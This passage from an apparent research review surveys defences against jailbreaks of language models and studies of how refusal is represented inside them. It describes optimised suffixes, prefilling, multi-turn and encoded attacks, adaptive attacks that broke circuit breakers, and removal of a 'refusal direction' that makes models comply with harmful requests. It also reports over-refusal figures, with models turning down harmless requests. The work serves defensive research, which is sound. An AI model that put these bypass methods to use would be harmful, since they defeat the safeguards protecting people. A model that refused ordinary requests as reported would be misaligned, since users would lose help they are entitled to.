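On MT-Bench, R2D2 scored 6.0, while Mistral's chat model scored 6.5 in one study and 7.6 in the other. Over-refusal was a much larger problem. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests as commands, the grammatical form of the harmful requests in R2D2's training data, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused to tell a story when given a command but agreed when asked politely. Standard knowledge tests did not reveal the problem because they leave out chat formatting. R2D2 had apparently learned to treat a style as a sign of danger, much like the models trained on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts without the harmless ones.

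### Perturbing the model's numbers

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Xhonneux and colleagues altered these numbers directly, which is far cheaper than searching for words. Finding one attack took 20 passes through the model instead of R2D2's 2,570. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), limits how far each embedding can move and takes ten gradient steps towards making the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ likely. It then trains the model with

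$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$$

and an SFT loss on harmless conversations. CAPO, a variant based on preference optimisation, needs no harmless data. Nobody can type a shifted embedding, so every text attack is new to these models. The tests used 40 harmful requests:

| Model | Optimised suffixes | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
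| Phi-3 Mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| with CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |

Training against perturbed embeddings also protected every model against suffix attacks, but it protected only some against PAIR. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for the transfer. It derives a bound, in a simplified model, on the loss under attacks in the original input space, and this bound falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows.

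Latent adversarial training moves the perturbations into the activations that pass between a model's layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbed the embeddings and four layers of Llama 3 8B, using the same form of loss as R2D2. The training data paired harmful requests with both refusals and harmful answers, and a KL penalty discouraged changes to the model's behaviour on harmless conversations. The search sought perturbations that produced the harmful answer. A version whose perturbations only pushed the model away from refusing gave much weaker protection against prefilling and suffixes.

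### Does the inner search do the work?

Both groups also trained models without perturbations, and their results disagree. With CAPO's loss on unperturbed requests, the ASR under optimised suffixes fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3 Mini, which is one request out of 40 in each case. The search seemed to be responsible for the entire benefit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that most of the benefit on Llama 3 8B came without it:

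| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | Optimised suffixes | Many-shot with suffix | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training, no perturbations | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| Worst-case perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for 84% of the improvement under both prefilling and suffixes. Only against PAIR was the search essential.

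The outer loss may explain some of the disagreement. CAPO minimises $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

With the $\beta$ of 0.25 used for Gemma, this loss reaches its minimum at $h=2$. Without a perturbation, training reaches that point once the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer have risen by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. With a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely, $h$ starts far below 2, so the model has to change much more. The loss that Sheshadri and colleagues used has no such stopping point. Their refusals were also more varied than the single sentence in the CAPO data, so the two ablations differ in both objective and data.

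A sharper test would compare worst-case perturbations with random ones of the same size. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) proposes adding random perturbations to selected layers while training with the ordinary SFT loss. Latent adversarial training also risks overfitting to patterns in the activations and generalising less well to natural harmful requests. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) found signs of both problems in models that handle images as well as text.

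### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as an alternative to adversarial training, because the method involves no search for attacks. It trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal activations it used to. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ be the activations of the original and trained models. For harmful text $x_s$ and harmless text $x_r$, the loss is

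$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(r_{\text{new}}(x_s),r_{\text{old}}(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|r_{\text{new}}(x_r)-r_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big\|$$

The circuit-breaker loss has two terms. The first pushes the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original model's, which is why circuit breakers produce garbled text. The second keeps the activations for harmless text in place. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

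This approach still depends on data, but the data need to cover harmful answers instead of every prompt that might elicit one. Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some harmful examples so that the model's existing refusals would not interfere, and this lowered the attack success rate. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest for similar categories, and broad categories transferred better than narrow ones. The form of the loss also mattered. One alternative, borrowed from work on making models forget, failed to converge.

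They also used the same data in a very different way, training a small classifier to read the activations of an unmodified Llama 3 8B and stop any answer it flagged as harmful:

| | Original | With classifier | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffixes | 44.5% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Optimised embeddings | 80.4% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
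| Average of five attack settings | 32.6% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Over-refusal | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The classifier achieved 87% of the average improvement without any change to the language model. This suggests the examples of harmful answers were useful regardless of the loss function, although no attacker had tried to fool the classifier.

Circuit breakers reduce ability only slightly, lowering the MT-Bench score from 8.05 to 8.00. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) measured over-refusal on Llama 3 8B at 16.5% with circuit breakers, 28.5% after latent adversarial training and 39.5% after ordinary refusal training. However, the training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, so scores on that benchmark make them look better than they are.

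### Worst-case loss and wider data compared

In February 2026, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, ran something close to the test that would separate objective from data. They argue that adversarial training makes a model robust around each training prompt but leaves large regions of ordinary language uncovered. To widen the data, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given a harmful answer, it generates prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful requests, Hu and colleagues kept the 16 generated prompts that worked best. They then trained Llama 3 8B with worst-case embedding perturbations, with the wider prompts, or with both:

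| Training | Optimised suffixes | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Worst-case perturbations | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Wider prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Each change fixed a different weakness. Training on worst-case perturbations stopped the attack that sends many random variations of a request, but did little against generated prompts. Training on a wider range of prompts stopped the generated prompts and left the model open to random variations. *MixAT* (2025) combines reworded prompts with embedding perturbations, but its attack success rate (ASR) was still 77% when a success by any attack counted, and all of those successes came from generated prompts.

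Much of the apparent large interaction in the column for any attack comes from how the column counts. Each change alone lowered the ASR by 12 points, so if the effects added, the combined ASR would be 76%, but it was 36%. A request counts as broken if any attack works on it. When two attacks work on a request, blocking only one doesn't change the result, so the figure can fall much further once both are blocked. No single attack shows an interaction like that, and the combined method did slightly worse against generated prompts than the wider data did alone. The generated prompts in the test came from the same method as those in training, though for different requests. The top row is the original chat model, which had no extra refusal training on the narrow data, so the table is not quite a full factorial experiment.

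With the loss held fixed, training on 16 generated prompts per request instead of one lowered the attack success rate under generated prompts from 54% to 22%, with little change in over-refusal. Training on the 16 least effective prompts left the attack success rate at 61%, higher than with one good prompt.

### Why robust learning can need more data

Hu and colleagues partly explain the narrow coverage with a result about image classifiers. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that even in a simple model of the data, learning to withstand small alterations can take far more examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs, whatever the training algorithm. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version in which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows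 with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

This can happen in an invented example where every input has 10,000 features, each equal to the correct label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner multiplies a single training example by its label and uses the result as its weights $w$. It classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. That sum times the correct label has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

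An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.5 can lower the sum by at most $0.5\sum_i|w_i|$. When the learner trains on one example, the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.1, so the best attack subtracts roughly 20,000 and makes nearly every answer wrong. When the same learning rule averages 25 examples, the noise shrinks and the average size falls to about 1.2. The best attack then subtracts only about 5,800, which the classifier withstands.

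It is unclear how far this applies to jailbreaks. Embedding perturbations are the closest match because they also shift many numbers slightly at once. But a jailbreak can replace the whole prompt, and a chat model starts from pretraining rather than from scratch. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, also reports that the size of the gap depends on the distribution of the data. The improvement from one generated prompt to 16 is consistent with the theory, but wider coverage would help ordinary training too. If the theory does apply to jailbreaks, training for worst-case performance would change the objective and also require more data.

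### Model size and computing power

Making a model larger does not reliably make it harder to jailbreak. In *HarmBench*, robustness did not correlate with size within six model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it differed greatly between families. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and algorithms matter far more than size, though the comparison does not show which of the two matters more. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, describes its results as consistent with earlier findings that size alone does not consistently improve robustness, while giving the attacker more computing power helps the attack significantly and predictably.

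A comparison at one attack budget can therefore mislead. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that a larger budget for the attack or the defence could drastically alter the results. However, adversarial training can be effective even on a small budget. Xhonneux and colleagues cut the search from ten steps to one and still lowered Gemma's ASR under optimised suffixes by 62.5 points. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on suffixes protects against quadratically longer ones, so doubling the suffix length in training would quadruple the length the model is protected against.

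### Testing the defences again

Published defences have often done much worse when other researchers adapted attacks to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks completely or largely bypassed 12 defences. Circuit breakers are a well-documented case. Within weeks of their publication, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate of embedding attacks to 100% with a few simple changes. Embedding attacks require access to the model's internals, but multi-turn conversations do not. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks succeeded against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. Its original tests, which used only single-turn attacks, had found an average success rate of 3.8%.

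The method that Hu and colleagues proposed has also lost ground. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested the released models again in October 2026. The columns give the ASR under any attack:

| Model and training | Hu and colleagues | Akhondzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 94% | 98% |
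| Llama 3 8B, perturbations and wider prompts | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, perturbations and wider prompts | 18% | 44% |

The biggest change was under PAIR, where the attack success rate on the Qwen model rose from 0% to 35%. PAIR's results depend on its implementation and budget, so the first evaluation was weaker but not necessarily wrong.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that the Qwen model had learned one particular refusal. Of 100,000 responses sampled for 100 harmful requests, 99.7% were identical. Training had made that refusal more likely than in the original model, and other refusals much less likely. When its response began with eight tokens of a harmful answer, the model no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text. The diffusion model had widened the range of prompts, but training still pushed Qwen towards a single refusal.

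Their own method, like that of Han and colleagues, trains the attacked model to match a frozen copy that sees only the original request. The attack success rate under any attack fell to 14% on Qwen and 8% on Llama. But the training data included suffixes, PAIR, random variations and generated prompts, all of which also appeared in the test, so the gain may come as much from the data as from the loss. Over-refusal was severe. The Qwen model answered 31.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 84.0%. It also described ending a Python process as inappropriate before explaining how to do it.

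They also trained Llama with ordinary SFT on refusals. After three rounds, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of the harmless ones. An ordinary loss could thus block the attacks by refusing almost everything. After one round, the SFT model answered 40.4% of harmless requests and the model trained with the new loss answered 75.6%, but the two also differed in robustness and in the loss used on harmless prompts. Without harmless prompts in training, the figures fell to 1.2% for the SFT model and zero for the other.

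## What refusal looks like inside the model

Two models can have the same attack success rate for different reasons. One may fail to detect the harm in a disguised request, while the other detects it and answers anyway. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by examining activations, the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing the next token.

The model passes each token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions:

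$$x^{(l+1)}=x^{(l)}+a^{(l)}+m^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the vector at the start of layer $l$. The term $a^{(l)}$ comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The term $m^{(l)}$ comes from an MLP block, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The vector at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. A direction in the space of these vectors is a fixed pattern of numbers, and a vector can contain more or less of it.

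### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction linked to refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations:

$$r=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}}x-\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}}x$$

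They calculated this at every layer for each formatting token after the instruction. From these candidates, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate instructions while changing other behaviour least. This is known as the refusal direction.

To test it, they removed it from every activation while the model ran:

$$x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In two dimensions, with $x=(3,4)$ and $\hat r=(1,0)$, this gives $x'=(0,4)$. The part along the direction disappears and the rest stays. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding $r$ to the activations had the opposite effect and made models refuse harmless requests. One of them declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

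Removing the direction lowered scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than a point on average. Scores fell more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, dropping by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

A model can still refuse without this direction. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed it from Llama 2 70B, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which includes safety instructions. Qwen models showed no such difference, even with Llama's system prompt.

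"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also examines one optimised suffix used to jailbreak Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests normally produced activations with a large component along the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix of the same length left that component large. The optimised suffix reduced it almost to the level of harmless requests. With this suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This connects the direction to a real prompt attack, but only for one suffix on one small model.

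### The finished model and its training

Removing the direction from a finished model shows that the model needs it to refuse reliably, but not which part of training put it there. Seven of the 13 models had preference training, and the other six learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone. The direction appeared in both groups, so preference training is not necessary for it. But a flawed loss and a narrow dataset could each produce the same direction, and we can only distinguish these causes by comparing models trained in different ways.

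Arditi and colleagues also caution that the "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, or have no simple meaning. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and others showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

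### What three losses changed in the weights

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared training methods using an artificial language, which let them control all the data. Each input combined tasks, which stood for verbs such as "design", with a piece of text, which stood for the verb's object, such as "bicycle" or "bomb". As in real requests, whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination. The researchers pretrained a small model on this language, taught it to carry out the tasks, and then trained it to output a null token for unsafe inputs.

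For this last step they used SFT, DPO and unlearning, which adds a term that makes the unwanted answer less likely. They then subtracted the old weights of an MLP layer from the new ones. Any such difference $\Delta W$ splits into simple parts, so that its effect on an activation $a$ is

$$\Delta W a=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern that the change responds to, $u_i$ is what it adds to the output, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. If a single part has $\sigma=2$, and $v\cdot a$ is 0.5 for an unsafe input and 0.02 for a safe one, that part adds 1.0 along $u$ for the first and 0.04 for the second. These figures are invented, but the changes in the trained models did respond strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. The $u_i$ pointed mostly in directions that the original layer had barely used, so the activations for unsafe inputs formed a separate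 cluster, dominated by one direction.

All three methods made this kind of change, but SFT separated the clusters least. DPO and unlearning also made the output less sensitive to small alterations of unsafe inputs, and Jain and colleagues found these models harder to attack. The loss may explain the difference, but DPO and unlearning also trained on unwanted answers that were absent from SFT's training data, and a higher learning rate widened the separation under DPO. When the researchers exaggerated SFT's weight change by moving further along $\Delta W$, the model became more resistant to jailbreaks and still performed well on safe inputs, so the original change was evidently useful but too small.

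Jailbreak inputs avoided refusal because they did not match the patterns $v_i$. One kind of attack used task tokens that were missing from the safety data but had the same function as tokens that were included. It exploits a gap in the data's coverage by design, since the model had learned to refuse the same task under another name. Another kind mixed safe and unsafe concepts in the text and succeeded 97.2% of the time against a DPO model. Asking for a safe and an unsafe task together succeeded 31.5% of the time. In the stronger attacks, the activations were close to those of safe inputs and $\Delta W$ had little effect on them, so the model carried out the task as usual.

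Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, so some resemblance to safe inputs was to be expected. They also found separate clusters of safe and unsafe requests in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, but compared these with pretrained versions that had neither safety training nor instruction tuning. In the artificial language, they found that three different losses all taught the model to recognise the unsafe inputs it had trained on, but left it with similar vulnerabilities to variations on those inputs.

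### Three kinds of training, three base models

Two experiments examined the effect of training in larger or more realistic models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) varied the training method, while *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) kept the loss fixed and varied the wording of the refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained each with SFT, with ORPO, and with reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the response first explains why the request is safe or harmful. The SFT data combined 16,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset with 4,000 from BeaverTails.

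The training data differed across methods, although the paper describes it as fixed. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it was trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds reasoning traces written by GPT-4o but keeps the ordinary SFT loss, so comparing it with SFT measures the effect of the responses. Comparing ORPO with SFT changes both the loss and the data.

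To find the components responsible for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activation with its value on a harmless prompt, and measured how much of the refusal disappeared:

$$\Delta=\frac{L(\text{patched})-L(\text{harmful})}{L(\text{harmless})-L(\text{harmful})}$$

where $L$ is the model's score for a refusal token minus its score for a compliant one. If $L$ is 6 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless one and 4 after patching, then $\Delta=(4-6)/(-2-6)=0.25$, so the component accounts for a quarter of the difference. A negative value means that the component works against refusal. The table gives the main effects in the late layers, where they were strongest:

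| Base model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head (−0.33) | One MLP block (+0.90) | Spread over MLP blocks |
| Gemma 2 9B | Even across components (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven MLP blocks (−0.44 and +0.25) | Even across components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP blocks that support refusal | One MLP block against refusal (−0.36) | MLP blocks that support refusal (up to +0.48) |

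Training changed the circuits, but the same method also produced different circuits in different base models. Some of the component rankings were unstable. For Gemma trained with SFT or ORPO, the rankings from resampled prompts had an average correlation of only about 0.4 with the original rankings, compared with 0.93 after reasoning-augmented SFT.

In all three base models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. The form of the responses seems to have mattered more than the loss, since SFT shares its loss with reasoning-augmented SFT but not with ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues, however, present the pattern as an effect of the training objective.

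### Circuits and attack profiles

The models also behaved differently under attack. The first column of results covers 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The second covers 420 prompts based on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. These 420 prompts fall into seven classes, including plain requests. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

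| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
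| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest ASR in every column, a much larger advantage than in Vennemeyer's averages.

The attack profiles are only rough because each class has 60 prompts, which gives a rate of 65% a margin of error of about 12 points either way. After SFT, Llama gave harmful answers to 65% of role-play prompts and 57% of prompts asking for an agreeable opening. Gemma's rates for similar attacks were about 50% to 60%. Qwen resisted such framings better but was weaker against encoded requests. Even after ORPO, it answered 11 of 60 requests with the vowels removed (18.3%).

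Nguyen and colleagues attribute these profiles to the models' refusal circuits. They argue that attention heads are sensitive to wording, so a model that relies on them for refusal is easier to fool by changing how a request is framed. Their results for Gemma do not fit this explanation well. After SFT, Gemma's refusal circuit was spread evenly over its components, yet the model was about as vulnerable to framing as Llama. After ORPO, its circuit was similarly even, but it resisted every attack in the StrongREJECT test. Qwen was already weak against encoded requests before any of this training, as the pretrained model answered more than 70% of them. This weakness looks more like an ability from pretraining that the safety data did not fully cover.

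Steering the trained models also suggested that the base model matters. Adding the refusal direction to the SFT version of Llama reduced its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from 35.5% to zero. In the SFT version of Gemma, even twice the nominal strength left accuracy unchanged and lowered the WildJailbreak ASR from 43.2% to 35.2%. Refusal and general ability apparently overlap more in Llama's activations, although the same nominal strength may not be an equally strong intervention in both models.

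### How repeated openings shape the refusal direction

Labunets asked why refusals of so many different requests should depend on so few directions, and proposed that the cause is repetition in the safety data. Refusals often begin with the same word. Let $h$ be the model's final activation before its response, and let $w_k$ be the vector it uses to score token $k$. If the refusal in the training data begins with token $r$, the gradient of the loss on that token is

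$$\nabla_h\big(-\log p_r\big)=\sum_k p_k w_k-w_r$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes $h$ towards $w_r$. If every refusal begins with the same token, training pushes the activations of all harmful prompts towards the same vector.

Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank. A matrix $M$ has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which give its strength along independent directions, and its stable rank is

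$$\text{sr}(M)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and $n$ if the matrix is equally strong in $n$ directions and zero in the rest.

For the first words of refusals, the stable rank has a simple formula. Take $N$ refusals and build a matrix $E$ with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The entry of $E^\top E$ in row $j$ and column $k$ counts the refusals that begin with both token $j$ and token $k$. No refusal begins with two different tokens, so every entry off the diagonal is zero. The diagonal entries are the counts $c_k$, the number of refusals that begin with each token, and these are the squared singular values of $E$. They add up to $N$, so

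$$\text{sr}(E)=\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}=\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k=c_k/N$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$.

Suppose 80 out of 100 refusals begin with "I", 10 with "Sorry" and 10 with "As". The stable rank is $1/0.8=1.25$. It would still be 1.25 if the last 20 refusals each had a different opening, because it depends only on the share of the most common opening. If there were four openings with 25 refusals each, the stable rank would be 4.

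The formula is exact for the first tokens in the training data but not for the gradients inside the model, which also depend on the model's predictions and its other layers. Labunets therefore ran experiments on OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one, Labunets kept the model fixed and raised the number of openings paired with the same 80 harmful prompts from 1 to 16. The stable rank of the gradients increased overall in the layers from the middle to the last.

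In the experiment that came closest to real safety training, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in equal shares, while the questions and the loss stayed the same. Labunets compared the runs at the first checkpoint where each model refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, activations on the refused questions were less concentrated, and removing the refusal direction reduced refusals by less. The largest reduction at any point in training was 55 percentage points (22 questions) with eight openings and 37.5 points (15 questions) with sixteen.

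The wording of the data can therefore change how a model represents refusal even when the loss function stays the same. But the attack in these tests removed one internal direction, which requires access to the model's activations. Labunets did not try prompt attacks or removing several directions at once, and says varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. Varied openings would also not help a model recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar code or language.

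Public checkpoints from OLMo's training show roughly when the refusal direction appears. Removing it had almost no effect on the pretrained model, which rarely refused. After SFT, removing it suppressed refusals. The direction changed little during DPO and reinforcement learning, but removing it after those stages suppressed more refusals. The stages differed in both data and loss, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

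Labunets's theory might also explain why Nguyen and colleagues found an unusual refusal direction after reasoning-augmented SFT. Their reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models began their responses to both harmful and harmless prompts with a reasoning trace, so the first token no longer distinguished a refusal from an answer. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Recognising harm without refusing

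A model may also detect harm and still answer. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Jiachen Zhao and others, which found that harmfulness and refusal are represented along separate directions, at different tokens of the prompt. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues point to a similar contrast for suffixes. The suffixes weakened the refusal direction they had identified, but Zou's group had found in 2023 that a harmfulness direction stayed largely intact.

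Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether a chat model's activations still indicate harm after it has started a harmful answer. They took the formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, inserted them again in the middle of an answer, and recorded the activations there. They trained a linear classifier on these activations, taken every 25 tokens from about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. Across several model families, it correctly distinguished harmful from harmless answers more than 99.5% of the time. A classifier that used activations from the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse.

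The inserted marker could also make the model refuse without any classifier. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, the attacker had prefilled 500 tokens of a harmful answer, and the figures give the share of attacks that ended in a refusal or a block:

| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Marker inserted, model continues | 90.8% | 79.2% |
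| Marker inserted, classifier decides | 100% | 99.7% |

The classifier's result is weaker evidence of recognition than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on thousands of labelled examples, and the information it extracts from activations may not affect the words the model produces. The experiment in the third row avoids this problem. The model received no new training and no new evidence of harm, yet adding a marker turned most of its harmful answers into refusals. The model had learned to refuse at the start of a turn, and the marker made the middle of an answer resemble a start. Shallow alignment would predict this tendency to refuse at the start.

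Recognition also lasted longer than refusal under fine-tuning. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless data cut the refusal rate of the model trained on recovery examples from 90% to 10% under 100-token prefilling. After 1,000 such steps on the ordinary chat model, the classifier still caught more than 99% of attacks. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it caught about 90% of attacks on Gemma and nearly all on Llama 2.

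In these cases the model had the information it needed to refuse, but training had not connected that information to a refusal in that position. Either new examples or a new loss could build the connection, so the finding does not show whether the data or the objective is responsible. It does make it less likely that prefilling works because the model cannot detect that the text is harmful.

Disguised requests may instead succeed because the model fails to recognise them as harmful. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks resembled safe inputs inside the model. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B in two dimensions, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the very start of the answer and separated only as it grew longer, after the model had begun to comply.

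## Whether training on reasons covers what examples miss

A model that misses the harm in a disguised request may do better if it first writes out what the request means. OpenAI based deliberative alignment on this idea. It is a training method for the company's o-series reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before each answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes earlier failures to models having to respond instantly and having to work out the safety rules from labelled examples without ever seeing the rules.

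OpenAI illustrates the method with a request in ROT13, the cipher that Wei and colleagues had expected to open the next gap in safety training. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, refers to the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the safety data included encoded requests, so it is unclear whether reasoning covered a gap in that data.

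The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Engineers take prompts labelled by safety category and put the written rules for that category in the system prompt. The model produces a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $y$. A judge model that also has the rules scores the results, and only the good ones stay in the dataset.
3. The engineers delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
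4. Reinforcement learning rewards good responses to safety prompts, with scores from the same judge.

Nobody writes a chain of thought or an answer by hand. The loss in the third step is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)=-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

The third step applies the ordinary SFT loss to a longer response, so it changes the data, and only the fourth step introduces a new objective. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) describes learning to reason as an additional training objective, but it too trains the model to imitate text. It reports that this generalises better to unfamiliar attacks than ordinary refusal training does.

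Through the second term, reasoning could cover inputs that the examples miss. If $c$ restates a coded request in plain English, the model can base its refusal on the restatement, which is in a form the safety data cover. But the model still has to write an accurate $c$ for a disguise it has never seen, and the first term trains it to write $c$ only for prompts in the dataset.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused harmless requests less often. It also reported that o1 reached the ceiling on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests and generalised well to unfamiliar situations. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) conclude from ablations that the supervised stage gives the model a strong prior for reasoning about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refines this reasoning.

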